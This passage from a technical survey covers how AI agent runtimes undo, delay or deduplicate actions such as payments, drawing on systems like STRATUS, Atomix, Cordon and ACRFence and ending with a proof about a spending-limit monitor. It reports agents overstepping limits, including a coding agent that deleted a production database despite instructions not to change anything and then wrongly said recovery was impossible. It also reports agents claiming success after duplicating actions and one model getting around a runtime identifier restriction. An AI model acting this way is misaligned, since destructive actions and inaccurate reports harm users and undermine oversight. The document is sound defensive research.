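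RAC also treats a tool as harmless if it can't find a compensation for it. Perera and colleagues chose this rule because many tools, such as one that prints text, have nothing to undo, and raising an error each time would disrupt normal work. In the invoice run, though, RAC would find no compensation for sending the receipt, so it would skip that step and report a completed rollback. A safer design would require the developer to mark each tool as harmless, compensable or irreversible, and would report any irreversible action still in place after a rollback. In RAC's published pseudocode, the rollback also stops at the first compensation that fails, so earlier steps aren't undone until the user deals with the error.

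### STRATUS: undo before trying again

In *STRATUS*, Chen, Pan and colleagues (2025) built a group of agents that repair failures in cloud services. The agents' developers decide in advance what the agents can undo, and the runtime rejects any command without an undo operation. It also converts some destructive commands into reversible ones. For example, when an agent tries to delete a file, the runtime moves the file to a backup volume instead.

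STRATUS measures the severity of a failure as a weighted sum of active alerts, broken service agreements and lost capacity. It then handles each attempted repair as a transaction:

1. Record the current state and its severity.
2. Run up to 20 commands. Before each change, save the affected object's state on a stack.
3. Measure the severity again. If it is no higher than before, keep the changes.
4. Otherwise, take the saved states off the stack, newest first, and restore them.

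In one of Chen and colleagues' examples, a faulty software update raises the severity from 15 to 30, and undoing the update returns it to 15. In another, moving work off a machine raises the severity from 12 to 18 and then lowers it to 9, so STRATUS keeps the change. Every transaction therefore ends with a severity no higher than it started with, and by induction no sequence of transactions can leave the system worse than when the agents began.

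This proof assumes that only one agent makes changes at a time and that undo restores the earlier state exactly. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that exact undo is difficult when applications keep their own data or contact outside systems. The proof covers severity only between transactions, so customers who use the service while the severity is 30 still see their orders fail, and the rollback doesn't bring those orders back. If a command corrupts customer records without triggering an alert, the severity stays the same and STRATUS keeps the change.

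Undo made a large difference in practice. On 13 repair problems from the benchmark AIOpsLab, STRATUS with GPT-4o gave these results:

| Version | Problems solved | Average time | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undo a failed repair, then try another | 9 (69.2%) | 812 seconds | $0.88 |
| Try another without undoing the first | 3 (23.1%) | 1,222 seconds | $0.93 |
| Try only once | 2 (15.4%) | 73 seconds | $0.16 |

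The version without undo took longer and cost slightly more, so extra computation doesn't explain the advantage of the version with undo. The best competing agent solved 6 of the 13 problems. STRATUS also solved half of the 18 problems in a second benchmark, ITBench, but that result is less informative because it could solve eight of the 18 by restarting the failed components, which cleared the benchmark's artificial faults.

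### Backups that the agent cannot delete

Moving a file to a backup volume protects it only if the agent can't also delete that volume. Two incidents with coding agents illustrate this risk.

In July 2025, the software investor Jason Lemkin was building an application on Replit, a platform with its own coding agent. The agent deleted his production database, which held real records, although he had told it not to change anything. It then told him that recovery was impossible. Lemkin tried Replit's rollback anyway, and it worked. A model can make confident claims about backups without checking them, so after an incident the operator should check the backup system directly.

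In April 2026, an agent working for the software company PocketOS deleted the company's production database with a single call to the hosting provider. The call also deleted the backups, because the provider kept them with the volume, the virtual disk that held the database. PocketOS used a surviving backup, about three months old, until the provider recovered the newer data.

According to *Can You Undo It?*, a credible claim that an action is reversible requires the earlier state, the authority to restore it, a verified recovery path, protection for later work, and no irreversible effects on the outside world. Lemkin had the earlier state and a working recovery path, but the agent's answer could have stopped him from using them. PocketOS depended on its provider for both the most recent three months of data and the authority to restore it.

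To recover data that an agent deletes, a company should keep at least one recent backup that the agent's credentials cannot delete. Those credentials also should not be able to shorten the time the provider keeps the backup or close the account that holds it. A second copy under the same credentials would protect against a broken disk, but not against an agent that deletes both. The company should also restore the backup from time to time on a separate machine, since an untested backup may be incomplete. Delaying deletions gives people another chance to step in.

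Even a well-protected backup can't restore changes made after it was taken. If the company copies its database at 2 am and the agent deletes the database at 5 pm, restoring the copy still leaves 15 hours of everyone's work missing. The restored database has no record of payments made in those hours, so someone has to re-enter them from the bank statement before the agent resumes, or it may pay the same invoices twice.

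## How can a runtime hold an action back until it is safe to release?

A runtime can prevent some damage by delaying an action until the agent no longer has a reason to take it back, whereas backups and compensations repair damage after the action has run. Databases have delayed actions this way for decades, but this is harder with agents because they often need the result of one action to choose the next.

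### The output commit problem

Before a system releases an output, it must make sure that it can recover the state that produced the output, whatever fails later. This is called the output commit problem. *A Survey of Rollback-Recovery Protocols in Message-Passing Systems* (Elnozahy, Alvisi and colleagues, 2002) gives the example of a cash machine, which can't take back money it has dispensed. If the machine's software crashes and restarts from a checkpoint taken before the payout, the customer has the cash but the software has no record of it.

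The usual solution is record and replay, with the added rule that the system must save every unpredictable input an output depends on before releasing that output. This adds a short delay before each output. The invoice agent's runtime would save the manager's approval and the model's payment request, including the key K-1, before contacting the bank.

However, agents also roll back for reasons other than crashes. An operator may reject the agent's work, or a supervisor may choose another branch. The runtime could still recover the state that led to the payment, but nobody wants to keep that state. The runtime therefore has to delay the payment until someone has accepted the work that led to it.

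A runtime can hold an action back by making it part of a transaction, whose actions take effect together or not at all. In *The Transaction Concept*, Gray (1981) calls irreversible actions "real". An aborted transaction must leave no visible effects, so real actions have to wait until the transaction commits.

### What carries over from databases

Database transactions have four properties, known as ACID: atomicity, consistency, isolation and durability. *Agentic Transaction* (Sun, Wang and Li, 2026) adapts all four to agents, but some fit agents better than others.

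Durability, which means that committed results survive a crash, carries over easily because a runtime can save files and records outside the model's context. Atomicity, the all-or-nothing property, carries over only in part. In Sun and colleagues' version, effects become visible once every required step and check has succeeded. Otherwise, the runtime rolls back or compensates for the recoverable effects.

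Isolation means that concurrent transactions don't interfere with one another. Agents are harder to isolate because they read widely, and whatever they read stays in their context and influences later decisions. Even an agent's own failed attempts can interfere with its work. On a set of data-analysis tasks, Sun and colleagues' agent scored 90.0% when the runtime kept failed attempts out of its files and memory, and 78.3% when it didn't.

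Consistency is the transaction property that carries over least well from databases to agents. A database can enforce an exact rule, such as that no balance may fall below zero, but few agent tasks have an exact rule for a correct result. Sun and colleagues' system instead looks for error messages, compares a small model's confidence with and without the evidence, and has a language model review the work. These checks don't guarantee that a committed answer is right. With them and the other transaction features, the system scored 74.6% on the full benchmark, compared with 64.0% for Claude Code with the same model, but it took more than twice as many coding steps.

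### Atomix: waiting for earlier work to finish

Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues (2026), in *Atomix*, separate running a tool from making its effects final. Their runtime handles a transaction as follows:

1. It opens a transaction for one phase of the agent's work and gives it a number, called an epoch. Lower numbers go first.
2. For each tool call, an adapter (a short piece of code for that tool) records what the call reads or may change, and which version the agent saw.
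3. The adapter assigns the effect to a class. Atomix runs reversible actions at once and keeps a compensation for each. It stages changes that it can apply later, such as writes to local files. It holds irreversible actions and tells the agent that they are queued.
4. When every call has returned, the orchestrator, the software that schedules the agents' work, seals the transaction. If another read or effect arrives after that, Atomix aborts the transaction.
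5. The sealed transaction waits until no earlier transaction can still touch the same resources.
6. Atomix checks that nothing the agent read has changed, and runs any extra check the developer has supplied.
7. If the checks pass, Atomix applies the staged changes and releases the held actions. Otherwise, it discards them and runs the compensations in reverse order.

The wait in step 5 ends when

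*F*(*r*) ≥ *e*(*T*) for every resource *r* that *T* read or may change

where *e*(*T*) is the transaction's epoch and *F*(*r*) is a counter for each resource, called its frontier. The orchestrator may raise *F*(*r*) to *e* only after every transaction with an epoch below *e* that touches *r* has committed or aborted. The seal is necessary because this condition means little if the list of resources can still grow.

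#### Two agents and one record

Suppose a local file says the company owes Northgate $500. Agent A adds a new invoice for $200. Agent B records a payment of $500 and emails Northgate the new balance. The correct balance is $200 in either order. Without coordination, both agents could read $500, A could write $700, and B could then write $0. The new invoice would disappear, and Northgate would receive the wrong balance. Atomix prevents this:

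1. A starts with epoch 1 and B with epoch 2. Both read $500, at version 7 of the record.
2. A stages a balance of $700. B stages a balance of $0 and queues its email.
3. B finishes first, and the orchestrator seals its transaction. The record's frontier is 1, because A could still change the record, so B has to wait.
4. The orchestrator seals A's transaction. Its epoch is 1 and the record is still at version 7, so Atomix writes $700 as version 8. The frontier moves to 2.
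5. B's wait is over, but B read version 7, which is out of date. Atomix aborts B's transaction and discards both the $0 and the email.
6. B tries again with epoch 3. It reads $700, writes $200 and emails the correct balance.

B has to repeat some of its work, including model calls. It also has to wait for as long as A takes. If A were waiting for a manager's approval, B would wait too, and if A froze, B would be stuck until the orchestrator gave up on A.

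#### How well Atomix recovers

Mohammadi and colleagues tested recovery on 30 customer-service tasks from τ-bench, a benchmark set in a simulated shop. They injected faults into 10% or 30% of tool calls. The faults included timeouts, duplicate requests and replies lost after the action had taken effect. A run counted as a clean success only if the agent completed the task without leaving duplicates or half-finished changes. In a separate test, they made 500 transactions fail after the agent had asked to send an email, and counted the emails that went out anyway.

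| Method | Clean success, 10% faults | Clean success, 30% faults | Emails wrongly sent, out of 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atomix | 73% | 57% | 0 |
| Restore a checkpoint and replay | 63% | 53% | 200 |
| Reserve, then confirm or cancel | 40% | 3% | 0 |
| Saga | 37% | 7% | 400 |
| No transactions | 27% | 0% | 500 |

Atomix's lead over checkpoints in clean success could easily be chance. In a larger test of 114 runs, the rates were 58.8% for Atomix and 53.5% for checkpoints, still too close to separate them. The difference in emails is clearer. A saga can't unsend a message, and an agent that replays from a checkpoint may send it again. All the methods delivered the 500 valid emails in a matching test, so Atomix didn't reach zero by blocking everything. Mohammadi and colleagues wrote their own versions of the competing methods, so these results don't rank commercial products.

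In another test, four agents tried to cancel the same order or change its address. Without coordination, the agents committed about five conflicting changes per run. Locking the order during each tool call barely helped, because another agent could change the order between the first agent's read and write. Atomix had no conflicts in 100 runs. Locking the whole workflow also prevented conflicts, but it made agents wait 45 milliseconds on average even when they worked on different orders.

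When Mohammadi and colleagues combined faults, conflicts and irreversible messages in one test, Atomix finished 65% of runs cleanly at the higher fault rate. Three simpler methods reached 62 or 63%, which is statistically indistinguishable from Atomix's result. Atomix's advantage over them is mostly practical, as an adapter takes about 17 lines of code, whereas the reserve-and-confirm method needs about 50 for each tool. Atomix adds under 8 microseconds per step, although waiting for other agents can take much longer. With a real model making the plans, agents in the combined test waited 635 milliseconds per run, compared with 1,651 milliseconds with a workflow lock.

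### When changes have to take effect immediately

Holding changes back is often impossible on a live system. An agent debugging a server, like a human engineer, has to apply a fix to see whether it works. *CoAgent* (Lyu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) therefore lets most changes take effect immediately and corrects conflicts afterwards.

One of their examples took place on Kubernetes, a system that runs applications across many machines. Agent A had to repair every service running a faulty version, and Agent B had to create a trial copy of one service. A listed the services before B's copy existed, and B copied the service before A had repaired it. Both agents reported success, but the trial copy still ran the faulty version. If either agent had finished before the other began, the copy would have been correct. Assigning each agent its own objects to change would not have helped, because the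 agents never changed the same object and B's mistake came from reading a service that A had not yet repaired.

Databases usually prevent such errors by locking records until a transaction finishes, or by letting transactions run freely and restarting any that relied on outdated data. Lyu and colleagues tested both methods on ten pairs of conflicting tasks, with ten trials per pair. With locks, the agents were only 1.04 times as fast as when they ran one after the other, because they often ended up waiting for each other and one had to start again. Restarting was slower than running them in turn and used 1.83 times as many tokens. Agents with no coordination were faster, but only 13% of their trials ended correctly.

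Lyu and colleagues' CoAgent fixes an order for the agents at the start. When an earlier agent changes something that a later one has read, CoAgent notifies the later agent, which repairs only the affected part of its work. In the Kubernetes example, B corrected its copy with one command. If changes arrive in the wrong order, CoAgent undoes them, using an inverse that each tool supplies in advance, and reapplies them in the right order. It holds back only actions with no inverse, such as payments and external emails, until every earlier agent has committed.

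Across the ten pairs, CoAgent was 1.4 times as fast as running the agents in turn and used 1.15 times as many tokens. In 5 of the 100 trials, an agent received a notification but misjudged whether it mattered. This mistake can't happen in Atomix, because its version check is mechanical. Lyu and colleagues prove that CoAgent's results match those of running the agents in order, but the proof assumes that every agent responds correctly to its notifications.

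### Cordon: checking the whole sequence

Atomix determines when an action may go ahead, but not whether it should. In one of Mohammadi and colleagues' tests, it committed all 22 transactions that broke a business rule, and blocked all 22 once they had added a check for that rule. Writing such a check is difficult when each step looks harmless. Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Cordon*, describe an agent that investigates an outage:

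| Step | Why it passes on its own |
|---|---|
| Read the application's logs | The agent needs them to find the fault |
| Summarise the errors | The command sends nothing outside |
| Write a note on how to fix the fault | It changes one file in the workspace |
| Post the summary to the team's Slack channel | The agent is allowed to notify the team |

The logs contain an API key, a password that software uses to access a service. If the summary includes the key, the last step reveals it to everyone in the channel. To prevent this, Cordon, Chen and colleagues' runtime, treats the whole task as one transaction:

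1. It applies file changes to a shadow copy, which the agent sees as its normal workspace.
2. It puts messages and other external actions in an outbox.
3. It records the lineage of each result, meaning the earlier results it came from. Here, the lineage is logs → summary → Slack message.
4. When the agent has finished, it checks the lineage, file changes and outbox together against the user's request, the agent's permissions and the company's policy.
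5. If the task passes, it copies the changes to the real workspace and releases the outbox. If not, it discards both. It can also ask a person to approve a particular action, and that approval is valid only for one action, one destination and a limited time.

One of Cordon's rules forbids any path from a secret, such as a key, to an unauthorised destination. A filter that searched outgoing messages for the key would miss it if the agent had encoded it, but the lineage would still show that the message was derived from the secret. However, Cordon may also stop harmless messages, because a summary counts as derived from a secret even if it leaves the key out.

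Chen and colleagues built 45 risky workflows, such as sending data derived from a secret or deleting many files at once. An ordinary agent carried out the harmful action in all 45, and Cordon stopped it every time. Imitations of nine existing types of defence stopped 14, missed 26 and detected 5 only afterwards. However, each imitation ran alone on five workflows, and a company would normally combine several defences. Chen and colleagues also designed the workflows around the kinds of risk Cordon checks for, so its perfect score is weak evidence that it would stop other kinds.

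When the user approved every request, the 45 workflows needed 45 approvals, and the average time rose from 25.6 to 31.4 seconds. When the user rejected risky requests, the average fell to 23.6 seconds, mainly because those tasks ended early. All of these workflows were risky by design, so the figures don't measure how often Cordon would interrupt ordinary work. On samples from two standard benchmarks, agents completed about as many tasks with Cordon as without it.

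### When an action can't simply wait

#### The agent needs the real result

If the runtime holds the Northgate payment, the agent has no bank reference to put in the receipt. Atomix can report only that the payment is queued. The agent could write the receipt with a placeholder for the reference, using the approach in *Speculative Interaction Agents* (2026). Agents in that paper issue a tool call before the call it depends on has run. The runtime holds unsafe calls until a commit point, then runs each one when the results it needs are available. But a placeholder doesn't help if the model has to read the bank's reply to decide what to do next. In that case, the developer has to commit the payment first and put the remaining steps in a second transaction, so a later failure would require a refund.

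Some services offer a hold, which gives the agent a real result without a final commitment. In Mohammadi and colleagues' travel example, the agent reserves a flight, a hotel and a car immediately and receives real confirmations. Atomix delays only the email to the traveller, and cancels the reservations if the trip falls through. But holds can expire, and the hotel in this example charges a cancellation fee.

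#### The tool has the wrong label

Atomix, CoAgent and similar systems rely on someone to label each tool correctly. When Mohammadi and colleagues deliberately gave the email tool the wrong class, 300 of 500 invalid emails went out. In another test, lists of affected resources that were too narrow caused 66 violations in 200 trials, while lists that were too broad caused none and only reduced how much work could run in parallel.

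The tool's provider often supplies the label. According to a Model Context Protocol (2026) blog post, an agent's software might automatically approve a tool that a trusted server labels read-only, and ask the user to confirm one labelled destructive. A dishonest or careless provider could label a payment tool read-only. Developers also disagree about what the labels should mean. *SPECMEM* (2026), a system that runs some tool calls before verifying them, lets any tool run early if its effects can be compensated. A developer who expects suppliers to give refunds could therefore mark payments as safe to run early. It is safer to hold any action whose label is missing or comes from an untrusted source.

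#### The outside service can't prepare

When the runtime releases both the payment and the emailed receipt, the payment may succeed and the email fail. Databases handle this problem with two-phase commit, in which each participant first guarantees that it can complete its part, and the coordinator tells them to proceed only when all have done so. Most banks' and mail providers' interfaces offer no way to give that guarantee, so Atomix has to release the actions one at a time. If one fails, Atomix retries a limited number of times, then stops and records what went out. No runtime can fix this without the services' cooperation, but a developer can reduce the harm by having the payment released first, because a missing receipt is easier to put right than a receipt for a payment that never happened.

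In *Runtime Authorization of Self-Generated Subgoals in Long-Horizon Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026), the runtime first creates a single-use reservation for one precise action, such as paying Northgate $500, and can later release only that action. The reservation lapses if the policy or any relevant data changes in the meantime. The reservation exists only inside the runtime, so the bank could still reject the payment.

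Many ordinary services support drafts and delayed sending. The agent can save the receipt as a draft for a person to send, or schedule the payment for the next morning. A draft is safe because it stays unsent until someone acts, but it takes up that person's time. A scheduled payment goes out by default, so the delay helps only if someone checks it in time to cancel.

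## What goes wrong when an agent resumes from an old checkpoint?

Delaying a payment no longer helps once the bank has accepted it. Suppose the invoice agent obtains approval A-17, pays Northgate $500 and crashes before it can email the receipt. The runtime restores the checkpoint from just before the payment, and every file and message matches the saved copy exactly. In that restored state, the agent has an approval and a payment still to make, so it will pay Northgate again unless something stops it.

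Wu and colleagues describe the problem in general terms. If a runtime saves a checkpoint at time *t*₁ and restores it at time *t*₂, the agent continues from the combination

(saved state from *t*₁, internal state outside the checkpoint, outside world at *t*₂)

When an agent resumes from an old checkpoint, the things it relies on may never have existed together. Wu and colleagues call the missing property execution continuity, which requires everything the agent relies on after a restore to fit a history that could have happened without the restore.

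### Why an idempotency key may not help

The idempotency key K-1 may not stop the second payment. As in the transfer to Bob, the restored agent writes its request again and may generate a new key, which the bank doesn't recognise.

In a test by Zheng and colleagues, who proposed ACRFence, Claude Code ran with the model Qwen3-32B and a simulated bank that ignored repeated references. The agent paid twice in all 10 runs restored to a checkpoint from before the transfer, and in none of the 10 runs without a restore. The difference is too large to be chance, but with only ten restored runs, the true rate of double payment after a restore could be as low as about 69%, and other models may behave differently. Zheng and colleagues also found reports of repeated tool calls or similar problems in 12 agent frameworks, none of which guarantees that an action takes effect exactly once. Khan found that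 one of these, CrewAI, restarts from the first task after a restore, contrary to its documentation.

Models don't always change the key. *Agent Recovery Gone Wrong* (Trofimov and Novikov, 2026) cites an experiment by some of Atomix's developers in which agents generated new keys in 29 of 66 recoveries. Small differences in wording can also affect whether a model retries with the right key. *RetryBench* (Liu, Liu and Lu, 2026) gave models the original key after a timeout and stated that the service would ignore a repeated request with that key. The prompt also contained a useless second key. GPT-5.6 Luna retried with the right key in 39 of 40 decisions when the second key was labelled "Alternative key string", but in only 10 when it was labelled "Candidate recovery key". Two other GPT-5.6 models used the right key every time.

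### Five ways a restore can fail

Wu and colleagues distinguish five kinds of failure. They ran 347 tasks from the benchmarks Terminal-Bench and AgentBench on each of LangGraph, CrewAI, Hermes, Cline and E2B, for a total of 1,735 executions. They restored a random checkpoint from each execution and used language-model agents to look for failures. Some executions had several kinds, so the rates add up to more than 100%.

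| Failure | What goes wrong | Example in the invoice run | Share of executions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incomplete internal state | The checkpoint leaves out something the agent needs | The conversation returns to step 1, but the ledger keeps its new line | 67.2% |
| Inconsistent checkpoint | The restored parts come from different moments | The agent remembers checking a corrected ledger, but the file is the uncorrected version | 28.2% |
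| Changed external state | Something the agent relies on is no longer true | Northgate has changed banks since the checkpoint | 11.4% |
| Divergent re-execution | The second attempt differs from the first, but earlier approvals or checks still count | The agent chooses another payee and uses the approval for Northgate | 67.7% |
| Unrecorded external effect | The restore removes the agent's only record of something it did | The agent regards the payment as pending after the bank has made it | 2.3% |

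The first two failures depend mainly on the recovery boundary. E2B, which saves a whole sandbox, had neither. All 489 inconsistent checkpoints came from Hermes and Cline, which can restore files and conversation to different points. But saving more internal state doesn't make the model act the same way again, and E2B's agents still diverged in about half their executions.

Agents can find it hard to notice that external state has changed because they often save vague references. Wu and colleagues counted 1,357 phrases in saved states whose meaning depended on outside circumstances, most often "now" (222) and "current state" (178). If the invoice agent saves the plan "pay the balance due now" and is restored a week later, the balance may be different. Saving the date, amount and account number prevents this ambiguity. The runtime should also recheck details that may have changed, such as Northgate's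 account number, before it pays.

Unrecorded external effects are rare in this study because few tasks in the two benchmarks make lasting changes to an outside service. Most involve local files, databases or simulated environments. An agent that pays invoices all day would run into this failure far more often.

None of the five rates measures real harm. Wu and colleagues forced a restore in every execution, but an agent in ordinary use may rarely need one. They also counted any difference that could affect the outcome of the task, even though a different second attempt may be as good as the first. However, they showed that an attacker could exploit all 30 of the failures they sampled.

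Trofimov and Novikov come closer to measuring harm. They studied agents that write short programs to operate simulated apps, mostly an online shop. Sometimes a program fails after some of its changes have taken effect, and the agent rewrites it and continues. The agent can then repeat work that has already taken effect, as it can after resuming from an old checkpoint, although no checkpoint is involved here. Of 143 such recoveries, 30 did harm, and none of the agents had repaired the damage by the end of the run. Adjusted for how the researchers chose the cases, the rate is 24.6% (95% confidence interval 15.6 to 34.4%). Twenty of the harmful recoveries duplicated something, four deleted data, and six made a new mistake, such as ordering the wrong product. One small model accounted for more than half of the cases and very few involved models from 2026, so the rate may not apply to current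 agents.

### Why changing the order doesn't help

A runtime can't close the gap by choosing a better moment to save its record. The payment happens in the bank's system and the record is in the runtime's, so a crash can always fall between them:

- If the runtime pays and then records the payment, a crash in between leaves a payment with no record. The restored agent pays again.
- If the runtime records the payment and then pays, a crash in between leaves a record with no payment. The restored agent skips it, and Northgate gets nothing.

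Wu and colleagues tested both orders, acting first and recording first, on 96 workflows that made payments, sent messages, or created or changed resources. They caused a failure between the two operations and resumed from the latest checkpoint. Acting first led to a repeated or skipped action in 90 workflows, and recording first did so in 93. The rates are high because every failure occurred between the two operations. They show that neither order is safe, but they don't measure how often a crash would happen at that point in practice.

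It is safer to save the intent before acting and the outcome afterwards, as Shepherd does. *Agent libOS* (2026), a runtime for agents, distinguishes three cases after a crash. If there is no saved intent, the runtime never sent the request. If there is an intent and the runtime can prove that it hadn't started sending, it can cancel the request and release the approval. Otherwise the outcome is unknown, and a timeout or crash doesn't count as evidence that nothing happened. The saved intent still identifies which payment to ask the bank about.

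### When is it safe to try again?

If the reply to a payment request is lost, the agent sees the same timeout whether or not the payment went through. Wang (2026), in *Callability Is Not Operability*, points out that better reasoning can't guarantee the right next step if the two cases look identical and require different actions. The service has to either reveal what happened or make it harmless to repeat the request. In Wang's tests with three models, tools designed to do this reduced the rate of duplicate effects by 56.9 percentage points.

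Liu and colleagues turn this into a rule. A retry is justified if at least one of two conditions holds:

1. The service guarantees that it will ignore a repeat under the key in the retry.
2. In every situation consistent with the evidence, the first request has ended without any effect and can't take effect later.

Checking the bank's list of payments often isn't enough to meet the second condition. *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Li, 2026) proves this by comparing two possible worlds in which a payment request without a key times out. In the first, the bank never receives the request, so an agent that always finishes its task must send it again within some time *T*. In the second, the bank is slow and makes the payment after a delay δ. New payments take a time λ to appear in the list. If δ > *T* + λ, the agent can't tell the two worlds apart before *T*, so it sends the request again in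 the second world too, and Northgate receives $1,000.

Li tested nine models in 25,930 simulated episodes with services such as billing and email. When only the reply was lost, the six strongest models almost always checked before retrying, and they duplicated the action in 0.5% of episodes. The rate was 56% when the first request was still in progress. When the network delivered one request twice, it was 74%, because the agent saw no error. The agents reported success in 90% of the episodes with duplicated actions, so a user reading the final report would have no reason to check for duplicates.

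An unreliable list of past actions can be worse than no list. The strongest models trusted such a list when a service offered one, and they duplicated about 30% of actions. They duplicated 13% when the service gave them no way to check past actions, in which case they usually asked a person.

Waiting longer before checking works if the service guarantees a maximum delay. With a fixed delay of 90 seconds, a policy of waiting 120 seconds completed 99% of Li's episodes without duplicates. With delays between 40 seconds and two hours, a one-hour wait reached only 84%, and episodes averaged 50 simulated minutes. When every service accepted idempotency keys and the runtime attached them, 94% of episodes completed without duplicates, and the average time was 1.5 minutes. Agents retried 432 slow requests with the original key, and none created a duplicate. The remaining duplicates occurred when an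 agent had sent its first request without a key or changed the key for the retry.

An idempotency key prevents a duplicate, but it doesn't show whether the first request succeeded. *Idempotency Is Not Recovery* (2026) found that unclear outcomes stayed unclear when the runtime no longer queried the receiver. The safest arrangement combines a saved record with a receiver that recognises repeats. *Nexus* (2026), a system for running agents across several machines, tested this with a crash after an outside service had completed an action but before the agent's side had recorded it. With both protections, none of six runs repeated an effect. The 18 runs without full protection repeated 30 effects in total, though all 18 produced the correct final output.

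### Handling a request after a restore

For the invoice agent, these findings suggest the following procedure:

1. Before the runtime contacts the bank, it creates the key K-1 and saves it with the exact request and approval A-17. It keeps this record outside the recovery boundary.
2. If the reply is unclear, the runtime asks the bank about K-1. If the bank honours keys, it can also send the same request again under K-1.
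3. After a restore, the runtime compares each new request with the saved ones. If the agent asks to pay the same invoice again, the runtime returns the recorded answer, "accepted, P-88", and sends nothing.
4. If the amount or payee differs, the runtime blocks the request until someone approves it.

The runtime has to control the key because models don't reliably reuse their own. In a small pilot, Trofimov and Novikov asked a model to label each operation with an identifier. When the runtime reported that an identifier was already in use, the model got around the restriction by writing a new one. Li recommends that the runtime keep one key for each intended action and replace any other key the model supplies.

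The third and fourth steps follow the ACRFence proposal, in which a second language model judges whether two requests have the same intent. It is meant to treat requests as the same if only the reference number differs, but as different if the payee changes. Zheng and colleagues did not build this defence, so nobody has measured how well it works. They acknowledge that the second model could misjudge a request or be manipulated.

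Comparing the content of requests automatically takes less effort but misses some cases. Trofimov and Novikov calculated the effect of having the runtime block any request that matched an earlier successful one. Depending on how strictly requests were compared, this would have caught every harmful change in 14 to 18 of their 30 harmful recoveries. But it would also have matched necessary changes in 30 cases. For example, an agent that has emptied a shopping cart may need to add the same product again. Northgate might also send two genuine invoices for $500, and the company has to pay both.

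### Approvals that have already been used

A runtime can use approvals to tell a repeated payment from a second genuine one. *Beyond Single-Use Tokens* (Xu, Fan and colleagues, 2026) identifies an action by its content and the particular approval behind it. Two invoices with separate approvals are then separate payments, while two requests under approval A-17 count as one. The runtime also has to recognise different ways of writing the same request, such as "$500" and "500.00 USD". Matching rules written for each tool reduced the share of equivalent requests that the paper's system missed from 13.9% to 0.9%. With those rules, the system never confused two different actions in a test of 648 pairs.

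A single-use approval code doesn't prevent a repeated action if the system that issues it will produce another for the same decision. Xu and colleagues gave agents unclear results after high-risk actions such as payments. The agents then requested an equivalent action in 39.8% of 10,152 runs. The rate was 58% after a lost reply and 24% after the runtime restarted the agent or passed the work to another agent. A system that tracked only which codes had been used rejected the old code every time but issued a new one for every repeated request.

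Their remedy is a permanent record for each approval, which moves through three states:

issued → prepared → committed

Before the runtime contacts the bank, it marks approval A-17 as prepared and derives the payment key from the approval's record. If several agents try to make this change at once, only one request succeeds. After a crash, the runtime continues from the prepared record with the same key, and it marks the approval as committed when the bank's receipt arrives. In 12,000 tests that killed and restarted the program at different points, no approval led to more actions than it allowed. This result depends on the receiver honouring the key. If the receiver doesn't, the record still prevents a second authorisation, but a retry after an unclear reply can pay twice.

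The service that checks approvals also needs a record of which ones the agent has used. Zheng and colleagues restored an agent to a checkpoint where it still held an approval it had since used. A service that checked only whether the approval was genuine accepted it both times, while one that kept a list of used approvals rejected it every time.

An approval should stay marked as used while the action's outcome is unknown. If the runtime made approval A-17 available again because the bank hadn't replied, the agent could send a second payment, and the delayed first one could still arrive after it. *KedgeFlow* (2026), a control system for company agents, therefore requires reliable evidence that the action had no effect, and protection against a late effect, before anyone issues a replacement approval. Under this rule, a crash can leave an approval marked as used for a payment that never happened,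 and KedgeFlow's current software can't repair such cases.

### Choosing the next step while the outcome is unclear

An agent may have other work to do while it waits for the bank, and some services support neither keys nor reliable queries. *Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a controller built for this situation. The controller keeps a list of everything that could have happened, given the evidence so far, and allows an action only if it would cause no new violation in any of those cases. For example, if a payment may still be in progress and its key has expired, the controller forbids a retry but allows a query or unrelated work.

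Zhu and colleagues compared ways of choosing among the allowed actions in 37 simulated cases. A planner that looked several steps ahead safely completed 28, as did three simpler methods, including a fixed set of rules. The planner took 9.5 seconds in total to make its choices, compared with 0.14 seconds for the rules, and saved only about 2% in simulated fees.

The planner's advice was more useful to language models. Two small models each worked on 29 of the cases. They safely completed 9 of the 58 runs when they had only the evidence, and 30 when they also received the planner's suggested next action. The controller's safety check blocked 317 unsafe proposals without the advice and 123 with it. Advice from the fixed rules might have helped as much, since those rules had matched the planner earlier, but Zhu and colleagues didn't test this.

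The controller also received a complete list of the ways each service could behave, including delays and failures. A company is unlikely to have such a list for its bank, and if the list omitted a possibility, the controller could allow a harmful retry. Even with the full list, the planner left nine of the 37 cases unresolved and passed six of them to a person. In one case, the action had succeeded, but no available evidence could confirm it.

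## How can anything be proved about an agent whose model is unpredictable?

Engineers know how to prove things about ordinary code, such as the records and keys that prevent a second payment. The model is unpredictable, especially if an invoice contains text written to mislead it, so these proofs cover the monitor between the model and its tools and make no assumptions about the model.

If a proof about an agent assumes nothing about what the model will output, it still holds after the provider replaces the model. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) represents the model as any function that takes text and returns text. *Methods for Formal Verification of Agent Skills* (Metere, 2026) treats the model as an adversary and requires only that the runtime can intercept every tool call before it takes effect. *Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues,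 2026) assumes that an attacker knows the monitor's rules and can make the agent issue any command, but can't alter or bypass the monitor.

### Proving a spending limit

Suppose the company lets the invoice agent spend at most *B* dollars. The monitor keeps a running total, *spent*, which starts at 0. When the model requests a payment of *x* dollars, the monitor does one of two things:

- If *x* ≥ 0 and *spent* + *x* ≤ *B*, it adds *x* to *spent* and sends the payment.
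- Otherwise, it blocks the payment and leaves *spent* unchanged.

The claim is that *spent* never exceeds *B*, for any sequence of requests *x*₁, *x*₂, and so on. Let *s*ₙ be the value of *spent* after *n* requests. The proof is by induction:

1. **Start.** *s*₀ = 0, and *B* is not negative, so *s*₀ ≤ *B*.
2. **Step.** Suppose *s*ₙ ≤ *B*. If the monitor allows the next payment, then *s*ₙ₊₁ = *s*ₙ + *x*ₙ₊₁, which it has just checked is at most *B*. If it blocks the payment, then *s*ₙ₊₁ = *s*ₙ, which is at most *B* already.

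There are no other cases, so the limit holds after every request, however long the run. With a limit of $1,000 and requests for $600, $500, $300 and $200, in that order, the monitor allows the $600 and $300 requests and blocks the other two. The proof doesn't depend on why the model generated those requests.

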